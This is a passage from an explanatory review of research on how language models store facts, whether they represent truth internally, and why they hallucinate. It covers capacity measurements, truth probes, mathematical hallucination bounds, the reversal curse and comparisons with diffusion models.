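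Meng and colleagues supported the account with interventions. They disturbed the embeddings of the subject until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal values piece by piece. Restoring the middle-layer values at the subject's last token often brought the answer back.

A model can take several layers to work out who the subject is. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work that described what a model's internal values represented at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". They represented a country in the United Kingdom after two layers, a royal title after four, and Diana herself only after six.

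### How many facts fit in the weights

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much a network can store by training it on short biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender at random, and varied the wording of the biographies. Because these details were random, a model could not infer them from a general rule and had to store them to get them right.

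They counted the stored information in bits. The program chose among 67,200 birth dates, so a date carries about 16 bits. A model that gives the right date a probability of one quarter is still 2 bits short of certainty, so it gets credit for 14. Adding up these credits and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio:

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people and P the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of the other attributes, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on names and attributes.

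When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made almost no difference. Differences between designs became visible only when each fact appeared 100 times:

| Design | 1,000 appearances | 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type | About 2 bits per parameter | About 1 bit per parameter |
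| LLaMA and Mistral types | About the same as GPT-2 | Up to 1.3 times lower than GPT-2 |
| GPT-2 type with smaller feed-forward layers | About the same | About the same |
| GPT-2 type without feed-forward layers | About the same | More than 1.5 times lower |

The design therefore affected how quickly models learned facts more than how many they could store. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the LLaMA design back toward GPT-2 one feature at a time and traced most of the gap to LLaMA's gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of internal values together and are harder to train. They note that even a factor of 1.3 can mean answering 70% of questions correctly instead of 90%.

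Trained transformers tend to store facts in their feed-forward layers, but the architecture doesn't require it. A network without any feed-forward layers stored just as much after enough training (last row of the table), so the weights of attention layers can hold facts too.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Each invented person has about 47.6 bits of attributes, so the model would have room for about 294 million people, or nearly 1.8 billion facts, ignoring the space for names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this capacity is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. However, their largest models had far fewer than 7 billion parameters and were trained on little besides facts.

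Other estimates differ considerably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, from a study of how much training data they memorise. It also cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, in 100 passes over the data. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that 7 billion parameters could hold all of Wikipedia, unless models trained in the ordinary way store far fewer facts than they could hold or the two studies count facts very differently.

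### Adding a lookup table

If much of recall is lookup, engineers could give the network a table for it. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, built such a table, called Engram. At two of a transformer's 30 layers, the last two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads. A gate then compares the retrieved values with the model's internal values at that point and shrinks the retrieved values if they don't fit.

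The comparison covered four models that used the same amount of computation per token. The first was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The second was a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each feed-forward layer into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The third had fewer of these parts and used the freed parameters for the table. The fourth had a larger table. All four were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

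| | Dense | Mixture of experts | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (rare facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, the table improved factual recall by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and a negligible 0.2 on PopQA, but it improved reasoning by 5.0 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gain on reasoning to the layers that the table frees for other work, since the fifth layer of the Engram model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without the table. Adding parameters improved recall much more. The mixture of experts scored 15.8 points higher on TriviaQA than the dense model, with no more computation per token.

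The gate tests only whether a retrieved entry fits the context, not whether the entry is true. If a document named the wrong city as Australia's capital, such a gate could suppress the correct entry.

### False facts take up the same room

The capacity experiments already test whether models store true facts more readily than false ones. The people in the biographies are invented, so the models reached 2 bits per parameter on fiction, and they did so across many different random draws of the data. A network would store a register of real birthdays in the same way as any of these draws.

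Real models also provide some evidence. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes two findings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The first study found that larger models generally gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones, and a later study found that this trend reverses at still larger sizes. One plausible explanation for the first finding is that the larger models had room to store more misconceptions.

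When the text contains two versions of a fact, storing both takes about twice the space, so a model that is short of space could still favour one. It might keep only the version that lowers its loss more, which would usually be the more frequent one.

### Why a network might track truth

A model that stores both true and false versions of a claim could still represent whether the version it is processing is true. Researchers look for such a signal with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether a statement is true from the model's internal values for it. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of those values with a threshold. Linear probes often do well on subjects as different as arithmetic and geography, even though pretraining data doesn't label sentences as true or false.

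Ravfogel and colleagues explain this with their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which states that true statements in text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the rest of the page better by assigning a higher probability to the claim that the Earth is flat.

They worked out how much this helps in a simplified world where each training sequence consists of two statements, such as "France, Paris" followed by "Churchill, British". With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise the program replaces both answers with random ones. A network that recognises the first statement as true can predict the second answer with certainty. If it recognises the first as false, it should spread its probability evenly. When there are many possible answers, the average saving on the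 second answer approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and zero if all are. This quantifies Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that tracking truth may be a good way to predict tokens. It also fits their remark that some environments put little or no pressure on a learner to form accurate beliefs.

The evidence that real text has this property comes from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles. Of about 71,000 events that annotators labelled as certainly true or certainly false, 2.1% were labelled false. Among pairs of events from the same article, both were labelled false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because such labels record how an article presents an event. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".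 The figures may therefore show that denials cluster rather than falsehoods.

### How normalisation can produce the signal

To see how a network could compute the signal, Ravfogel and colleagues cut a transformer down to one layer, with no feed-forward part and with attention that simply averages the tokens so far. After training, the weights had a clear structure. "France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts a marker for "France". "Paris" does the reverse, adding the marker for "France" and subtracting the prediction of "Paris". Writing x for the subject, y for the stated answer and g(x) for the usual answer, the two together contribute

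ζ = −α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

where e marks subjects, u marks predicted answers, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that usually goes with y, and the α and β are positive numbers. If the statement is "France, Paris", the terms cancel in pairs. If it is "France, Rome", they leave four remainders: France, Italy, Paris and Rome. The squared length of ζ is then larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which equals 4 if all the coefficients are 1.

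Layer normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. If the rest of the list has length 1, the whole list has length 1 after a true opening statement and √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, after a false one. Normalisation divides every entry by the total length, so the prediction for the second answer is 2.24 times larger after a true statement, which makes the model's output more confident. After a false statement, the leftover "Paris" also competes with the right answer.

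The same division lets a linear probe distinguish true statements from false ones. Some entries, such as those marking a token's position, start with the same value in every statement, but after normalisation they are larger for true statements, so a threshold can separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe could do this at the first answer in their toy model.

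A one-layer model with all its weights trainable, trained on 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples. At that stage it predicted the usual answer with near certainty even after a false statement. The truth signal emerged abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. Larger shares of true text delayed the signal but didn't prevent it, even at 99.9%. With only true sequences, the fully trainable model never developed it.

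In this world, the "true" answer, given by the function g, is just the one that appears most often with a subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. As in the renaming argument, swapping "Paris" and "Rome" throughout the text would make "France, Rome" the statement that cancels. The false answers were also random, so the model never encountered a coherent error.

### Checks in larger models

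Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers with feed-forward layers that they trained on English sentences about facts such as where people work. These sentences also came in pairs that were either both true or both false, so the result shows that ordinary transformer parts can learn the signal when the text contains this pattern, but not how strong the pattern is on the web.

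The experiment on a model trained on real text used LLaMA3-8B and sentences about the languages people speak. Two false sentences before a question lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.6 compared with two true ones, as the hypothesis predicts. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Shifting the model's internal values toward the "true" side tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences, so the signal affects the model's predictions.

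They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training. Their probe had to tell whether the preceding statements were true, and its score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation:

| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 (end) | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The signal rose alongside recall, not after recall was complete. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model is continually exposed to new facts. A more serious difference is that they found no evidence in Pythia that normalisation creates the separation. The signal built up gradually over many layers, so real models may well compute it in some other way.

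### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi and colleagues had earlier proposed that models group similar sources into "personas". News organisations such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share beliefs and a writing style, and conspiracy sites share different ones. A model can infer from the context which persona it is continuing, then predict claims that fit it.

Their evidence from a real model came from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. A probe given only Alpaca's internal values for a TruthfulQA question could predict whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines how many of the relevant cases a classifier catches with how often the cases it flags are correct). That is better than guessing but far from reliable. Prediction was easier for questions about economics than for those about stereotypes.

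Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74.4% of the others truthfully, up from 39.0%. After training on untruthful answers, it answered only 9.8% truthfully. The questions concerned unrelated facts, so Joshi and colleagues argue that the training must have selected a persona. They also point out that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have learned a habit specific to the test. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found that truthful training raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Untruthful training still lowered it to 30.7%.

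The experimenters used a small arithmetic world so that they could control the text. Each line named a source and gave an equation with an invented symbol. Every symbol had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so combining 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. The experimenters picked one meaning at random and called it true. In one version of the text, some sources used the true meaning of every symbol at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. In the other version, each source was truthful about different symbols, so no group of sources was generally truthful.

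Four-layer transformers learned to generalise only when the training text contained a consistent group of truthful sources. When a source had used the true meaning of three symbols, the model predicted that it would also use the true meaning of a fourth. Without such a group, the model predicted that even the most truthful source would use the false meaning, because the most similar source in the training text had done so.

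Probes also showed that these models computed both the true and the false answer before giving one, which is direct evidence that a network can represent both at once. From the values just before the answer, a probe could read the true result with at least 92% accuracy and the false result with at least 79%, whether or not the source was truthful. For an unrelated operation, the corresponding figures were below 48% and 26%.

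The experiment shows that models can group sources, but it gives no reason to think they favour the truthful group, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the training text unchanged.

The two explanations make different predictions about an error in encyclopedic prose. A model that relied on the style of the source would treat the error as true, whereas one that compared the statement with a stored fact, as in the one-layer transformer, would detect the mismatch, but only if it had learned the fact. It may not have learned the relevant fact about an obscure subject, and models often invent answers to questions about such subjects.

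### Whether probes find truth or something close to it

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that probes detect truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. When they negated these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored slightly below 20%, so these probes seem to have responded mostly to the rest of the sentence. Adding the original facts and several hundred other negated statements to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

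They also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes them apart. A probe can score perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without a negation and 0 to every sentence with one. In two of the three layers tested, the probes did almost exactly that. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible.

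Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection, which would apply even if a better technique avoided that particular failure. If a probe tracked "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", its probabilities for that property and its opposite would still add up to 1, so researchers can't use consistency to tell which property it tracks. Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know, and most of those are also widely believed or easy to look up. The signal in the one-layer model tracks the usual answer, which suggests that this worry is justified.

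Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly might not reveal anything the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor who makes accurate forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions. Pushing LLaMA3-8B toward the "true" side partly answers this objection by showing that the direction influences the output, but the direction could still stand for something other than truth, such as common belief.

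Later results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. In their 2025 review of the evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues describe the signal as generally robust for simple facts that appear often, but add that its direction can shift when a sentence contains a negation and that probes may pick up peculiarities of a particular dataset. They trained their own small English-language models on one type of fact at a time, so those experiments don't test whether a signal learned from facts about workplaces, for example, also works for facts about languages. A probe's high accuracy on familiar kinds of statement is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on disputed or obscure ones.

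### What the design contributes to the signal

The training text determines which statements end up on the "true" side and whether the network learns to separate true statements from false ones at all. Two results illustrate this, and neither required a change to the network. In the fully trainable one-layer models, the signal disappeared when the text contained no falsehoods. In the arithmetic experiment, consistent generalisation depended on having a group of similar sources.

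The design determines how the network can compute the signal. The one-layer model needs a way to combine a subject with its stated answer and a way to rescale the result. In a transformer, attention combines them and layer normalisation rescales the result, but neither function is obviously specific to transformers. Mamba models also normalise their internal values, and a recurrent state can combine two tokens as well as an average can. The method also varies within a single design. In four of five random starts, a three-layer transformer detected whether the first statement was true at that statement's answer and then copied the result forward, but not in the fifth.

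Training a state-space model on the same pairs of statements would show whether attention makes the signal stronger or quicker to appear. Replacing the random false answers with consistent, equally common ones would test whether either design favours true answers. Both experiments would need little compute, since Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their small models in half an hour or less.

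## What the training objective and the order of generation add

A network can encode whether a statement is true and still produce the false version, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. The training objective could therefore cause errors that people attribute to the transformer, and so could generating text one token at a time. Mamba models share both features, so neither is specific to attention.

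### A loss with no term for truth

Because the cross-entropy loss has no term for truth, a myth in the training text counts as much as a fact. Take a question on which 70% of texts repeat a myth and 30% state the fact, with a single token deciding between them. If the model gives the myth a probability of m, its average loss at that token is

L(m) = −0.7 log₂ m − 0.3 log₂(1 − m)

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero. This requires 0.7/m = 0.3/(1 − m), so m = 0.7, which is the myth's frequency in the text.

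| Probability of the myth | Probability of the fact | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 |

If a model favoured the fact, as in the first row, training would push it back toward the myth. If the software then always picks the most probable token, users see the myth every time, even though 30% of the texts stated the fact.

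The surrounding text can change this prediction. Suppose a fifth of the texts are reference works and 90% of those state the fact, which leaves 15% of the other texts stating it. A model that can tell the two kinds apart can give the fact a probability of 0.9 in reference works and 0.15 elsewhere, which lowers the average loss from 0.88 to 0.58 bits. The objective therefore rewards a model for learning which sources are accurate, as in the persona experiments, but it also rewards repeating the myth in the other four-fifths.

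A model may also follow a frequent association even when it can correctly state the facts that contradict it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions. Each question gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. When the candidates appeared by name only, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

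Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in the training text. Their theory assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The companies don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often each association appears. The experiment gives stronger evidence that models fail to use facts they have stored than it does that frequency is the reason.

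### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that removing every myth from the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements. It gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Sentences like this are common, so a good predictor should give them some probability. But if it generates one by itself, the details will almost certainly be false.

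Kalai and Vempala's argument is about arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays in the renaming argument, which no rule connects to other facts. It also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. For generated text, Kalai and Vempala group pieces of information by how probable the model makes them, and a model is calibrated if it generates each group about as often as that group occurs in real text.

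A calibrated model has to give some probability to birthdays it has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as roughly the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of future birthday statements will concern birthdays missing from that text. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements should therefore also concern unseen birthdays. The model can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If it stated only familiar birthdays instead, it would mention them more often than real text does and would no longer be calibrated.

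Under certain regularity conditions, Kalai and Vempala prove that with a probability of at least 99%

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. For the lunch sentence, false versions vastly outnumber true ones, so the third term is tiny. For birthdays, it is 300/364, or 0.82. This bound would therefore guarantee no errors at all about birthdays even if 80% of them appeared only once.

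### Why generating is harder than judging

A later result does cover birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements for this task come from the training text, and the rest are errors chosen at random. The researchers assume that all the statements from the training text are valid.

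Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "rejects" it otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways:

- It may accept a fraction a of the errors. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least a fraction a of the time.
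- It may reject valid statements that make up a fraction r of real text. If the model is calibrated, rejected statements also make up about r of its output. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder consists of errors.

Each half of the test counts equally, so the misclassification rate is (a + r)/2. Adding the two kinds of generated error gives

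generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the model's miscalibration, measured as the difference between how often accepted statements occur in its output and in real text. When the training data gives no way to tell valid statements from errors, the misclassification rate approaches 1/2 and the generation error rate approaches 1.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should keep δ small. One can adjust a model by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. As s moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, so training would tend to make it.

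For arbitrary facts, the result becomes a bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound states that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for a million. The paper's rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for large datasets. The bound can't be made much stronger, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate.

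"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's theory predicts this sort of error, although the paper did not check how often his birthday appears in the model's training text.

### What the bound leaves to the architecture

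Both proofs apply to any procedure that turns training text into probabilities, with or without attention or layers, so the same bound would apply to a state-space model trained on the same text. This counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that such errors result from the transformer's design.

The bound is a minimum, however, and a poor design can add more errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because the last two words are the same. It gives "her mind" the same probability after both, though that ending is right only for the first, so its average error rate is at least 50%. A transformer doesn't have this problem because it can also use the pronoun at the start of the sentence.

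The theory also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly or follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala observe that the titles of research articles usually appear in many places, so inventing them isn't statistically inevitable, though models notoriously do it. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause and that different architectures might reduce such errors. A comparison of architectures would therefore be most informative on recurring facts.

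### What the proofs assume

In both proofs, the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text, which contains errors, to make even more errors. They also assume that each fact has only one wording and that the questions people ask resemble those in the training data.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia would count as a fact, and a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. The framework therefore measures agreement with the source, as the training loss does.

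Both proofs also assume that unseen facts are unpredictable. In the 2025 proof, each correct answer is random and independent of the others, while in the earlier one, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get a new sum right.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that errors are unavoidable for one-off details but not for recurring patterns such as grammar.

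### Escaping the bound

A model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. This makes δ large, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The result therefore applies to base models that fit their training text well. Post-training can make a model abstain more, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most evaluations discourage this by giving "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

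Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and they make the same basic assumptions as Kalai and Vempala. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate, because these assumptions treat everything in the training data as fact. Das and Srivastava's bound holds for any amount of training data, whereas Kalai and Vempala's weakens as the data grows unless they add another assumption. The shared assumptions exclude new statements that a model could work out from a rule, so the result doesn't show that all originality leads to falsehood.

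In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, a response to OpenAI's short research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Russ Abbott objects that the company confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. He has a point about pretraining, which teaches a model to produce text like its data, valid or not. The proof distinguishes the two by assuming that all the training text is valid, so his objection concerns how far the result applies to real text, not whether the mathematics is correct.

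A different proof of inevitability uses computability theory to show that any model must fail on some of infinitely many possible inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of such failures as small as one likes. This is compatible with the singleton bound, which also shrinks when fewer facts are rare. But collecting more text may not reduce the share of rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows.

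Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied how well the bound predicts the behaviour of trained models, using controlled experiments with statements such as who directed a film. They focused on the qualitative relationship between rare facts, miscalibration and hallucination, and did not treat the formula as an exact forecast.

### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued in talks that generating text token by token makes long answers unreliable. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and the model can never recover. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

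(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, about 37% of 100-token answers would be free of errors, and only 0.7% of 500-token answers.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model that makes no errors on nine-tenths of its subjects but gets 10% of tokens wrong on the rest still has an average error rate of 1% per token, but about 90% of its 100-token answers contain no errors. Real errors probably cluster in this way to some extent, since a model that gets one detail about an obscure person wrong is unlikely to get the others right.

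A model can also detect a contradiction in its output and replace the wrong intermediate result. If it corrected nine out of ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall from 1% to 0.1% per token, and about 90% of 100-token answers would be correct. Longer output can even improve accuracy. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

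Kalai and Vempala conclude that, from a statistical point of view, token-by-token prediction doesn't cause hallucination. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so learning to predict the next token is the same objective as learning to predict whole documents. They allow that a real transformer, with limited computation, may still begin a sentence it can't finish truthfully.

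LeCun's formula overstates the problem, but training and generation differ in a way that could make errors spread. During training, the model predicts each token from real text. During generation, it predicts from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes unlike those in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Evidence on whether models recover from errors is mixed. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models partly recovered from inserted errors. They also cite experiments in which models generated further claims in support of an early wrong answer, but rejected those claims when asked about them separately.

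### Replacing the first wrong fact

The second of those findings suggests that a model may contain the correct information but still make an error because its earlier words influence what it generates next. Sadi and colleagues tested this explanation by giving 200 SimpleQA questions to each of three instruction-tuned models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons before answering, and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. Of the 600 responses, 128 contained a wrong fact and at least one further claim that built on it. The researchers removed 17 unsuitable responses, such as those with hedging, which left 111.

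They cut each response off at the first wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one and had the model continue. In a control condition, they inserted a different wrong fact. They also asked each question again in a fresh prompt. Two annotators then counted the unsupported or false claims that followed the replaced fact, without knowing which condition each response came from.

With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The median continuation was 28 words long, compared with 29 in the original responses, so shorter answers do not explain the improvement.

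Supplying the correct fact helped no more than supplying a different wrong one. It should have helped more if the models had known the right answer but had already committed themselves to a false start. Among the 97 items where the model continued in both conditions, 54.6% of continuations were free of errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the different wrong fact, a difference well within chance. When asked the question afresh, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so for almost all of these questions they had no suppressed knowledge that the correction could have brought out.

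Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Any replacement may break the chain of claims that the original error supported, or the later errors may be separate inventions that happen to occur less often after different words. The second explanation is more plausible because of how they chose the responses. They kept only those in which the model had already built on its mistake, so a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors even if the replaced fact had no influence. Having the model continue after a reworded version of its original error would show how much of the drop comes from this selection.

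None of the 111 original responses corrected itself, which supports LeCun's assumption. But the experiment used obscure questions that the models could hardly answer, so its results may not apply to familiar subjects, where a model has the knowledge to correct a mistake. In addition, 72 of the 111 responses came from one model, ALLaM-2-7B. Only Qwen3.6-27B seemed to do better with the correct fact than with the wrong one, with later errors in 3 of 14 answers compared with 7 of 14, and those numbers are too small to be conclusive.

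### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked who or what B is. Researchers have traced this failure, known as the reversal curse, to the training objective and the data, though it also seems to show a defect in the network, since "A is B" and "B is A" express the same fact.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The training data alone could explain this gap, because there are far more articles about Tom Cruise that mention his mother than articles about her. They therefore fine-tuned models on invented facts, each stated in only one order. When a question reversed that order, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Yet models could reverse a fact when it appeared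 in the prompt, so the transformer can perform this reversal.

The loss explains part of this. When a text reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss rewards the model for predicting the mother's name from the son's, but not the son's from the mother's. In a standard transformer, attention also runs only backwards, so the network processes the son's name without using the mother's, which comes later. Because the objective and the architecture impose the same direction, it is hard to tell which is responsible. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) links the reversal curse to one-way attention in its introduction and to the training objective a page later.

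Experiments that change one of these factors at a time give a clearer picture:

- **Data.** Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the left-to-right objective and added reversed copies of the training text. Models did much better on reversed questions, particularly when the reversal kept the words of each name in their normal order.
- **Objective.** Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trained models to predict tokens from many different parts of the surrounding text instead of only from what came before. This also greatly improved recall in the reverse direction.
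- **Architecture.** Kitouni and colleagues found that simply letting attention run in both directions was not a reliable remedy.

Changing either the data or the objective can therefore remove much of the failure, so it makes little sense to call either one the sole cause. The reversal curse arises when text states a fact in one order and the loss trains the model to predict it only in that order. Both orders are equally true, so a model whose architecture favoured truth should have learned the second from the first.

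### Generating text in a different order

Diffusion language models start with a passage in which every token is hidden and fill in tokens over a series of steps, in an order that can vary rather than strictly left to right. Attention runs in both directions, so a token near the start can depend on one near the end. If errors came mainly from committing to early words, these models should hallucinate less than left-to-right models.

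Guo and Tan tested this in April 2026 with two pairs of base models. They asked short factual questions, requested longer encyclopedic answers and asked about things that don't exist:

| | LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: hallucination rate | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Short questions: correct answers | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
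| Short questions: refusals | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Long answers: precision of claims | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
| Invented things accepted as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every measure of accuracy in the table, but neither pair isolates the effect of generation order. LLaMA-3 and LLaDA have similar designs and sizes, but separate teams trained them on different text. LLaDA may have done worse because its training text contained fewer of the facts or repeated them less often.

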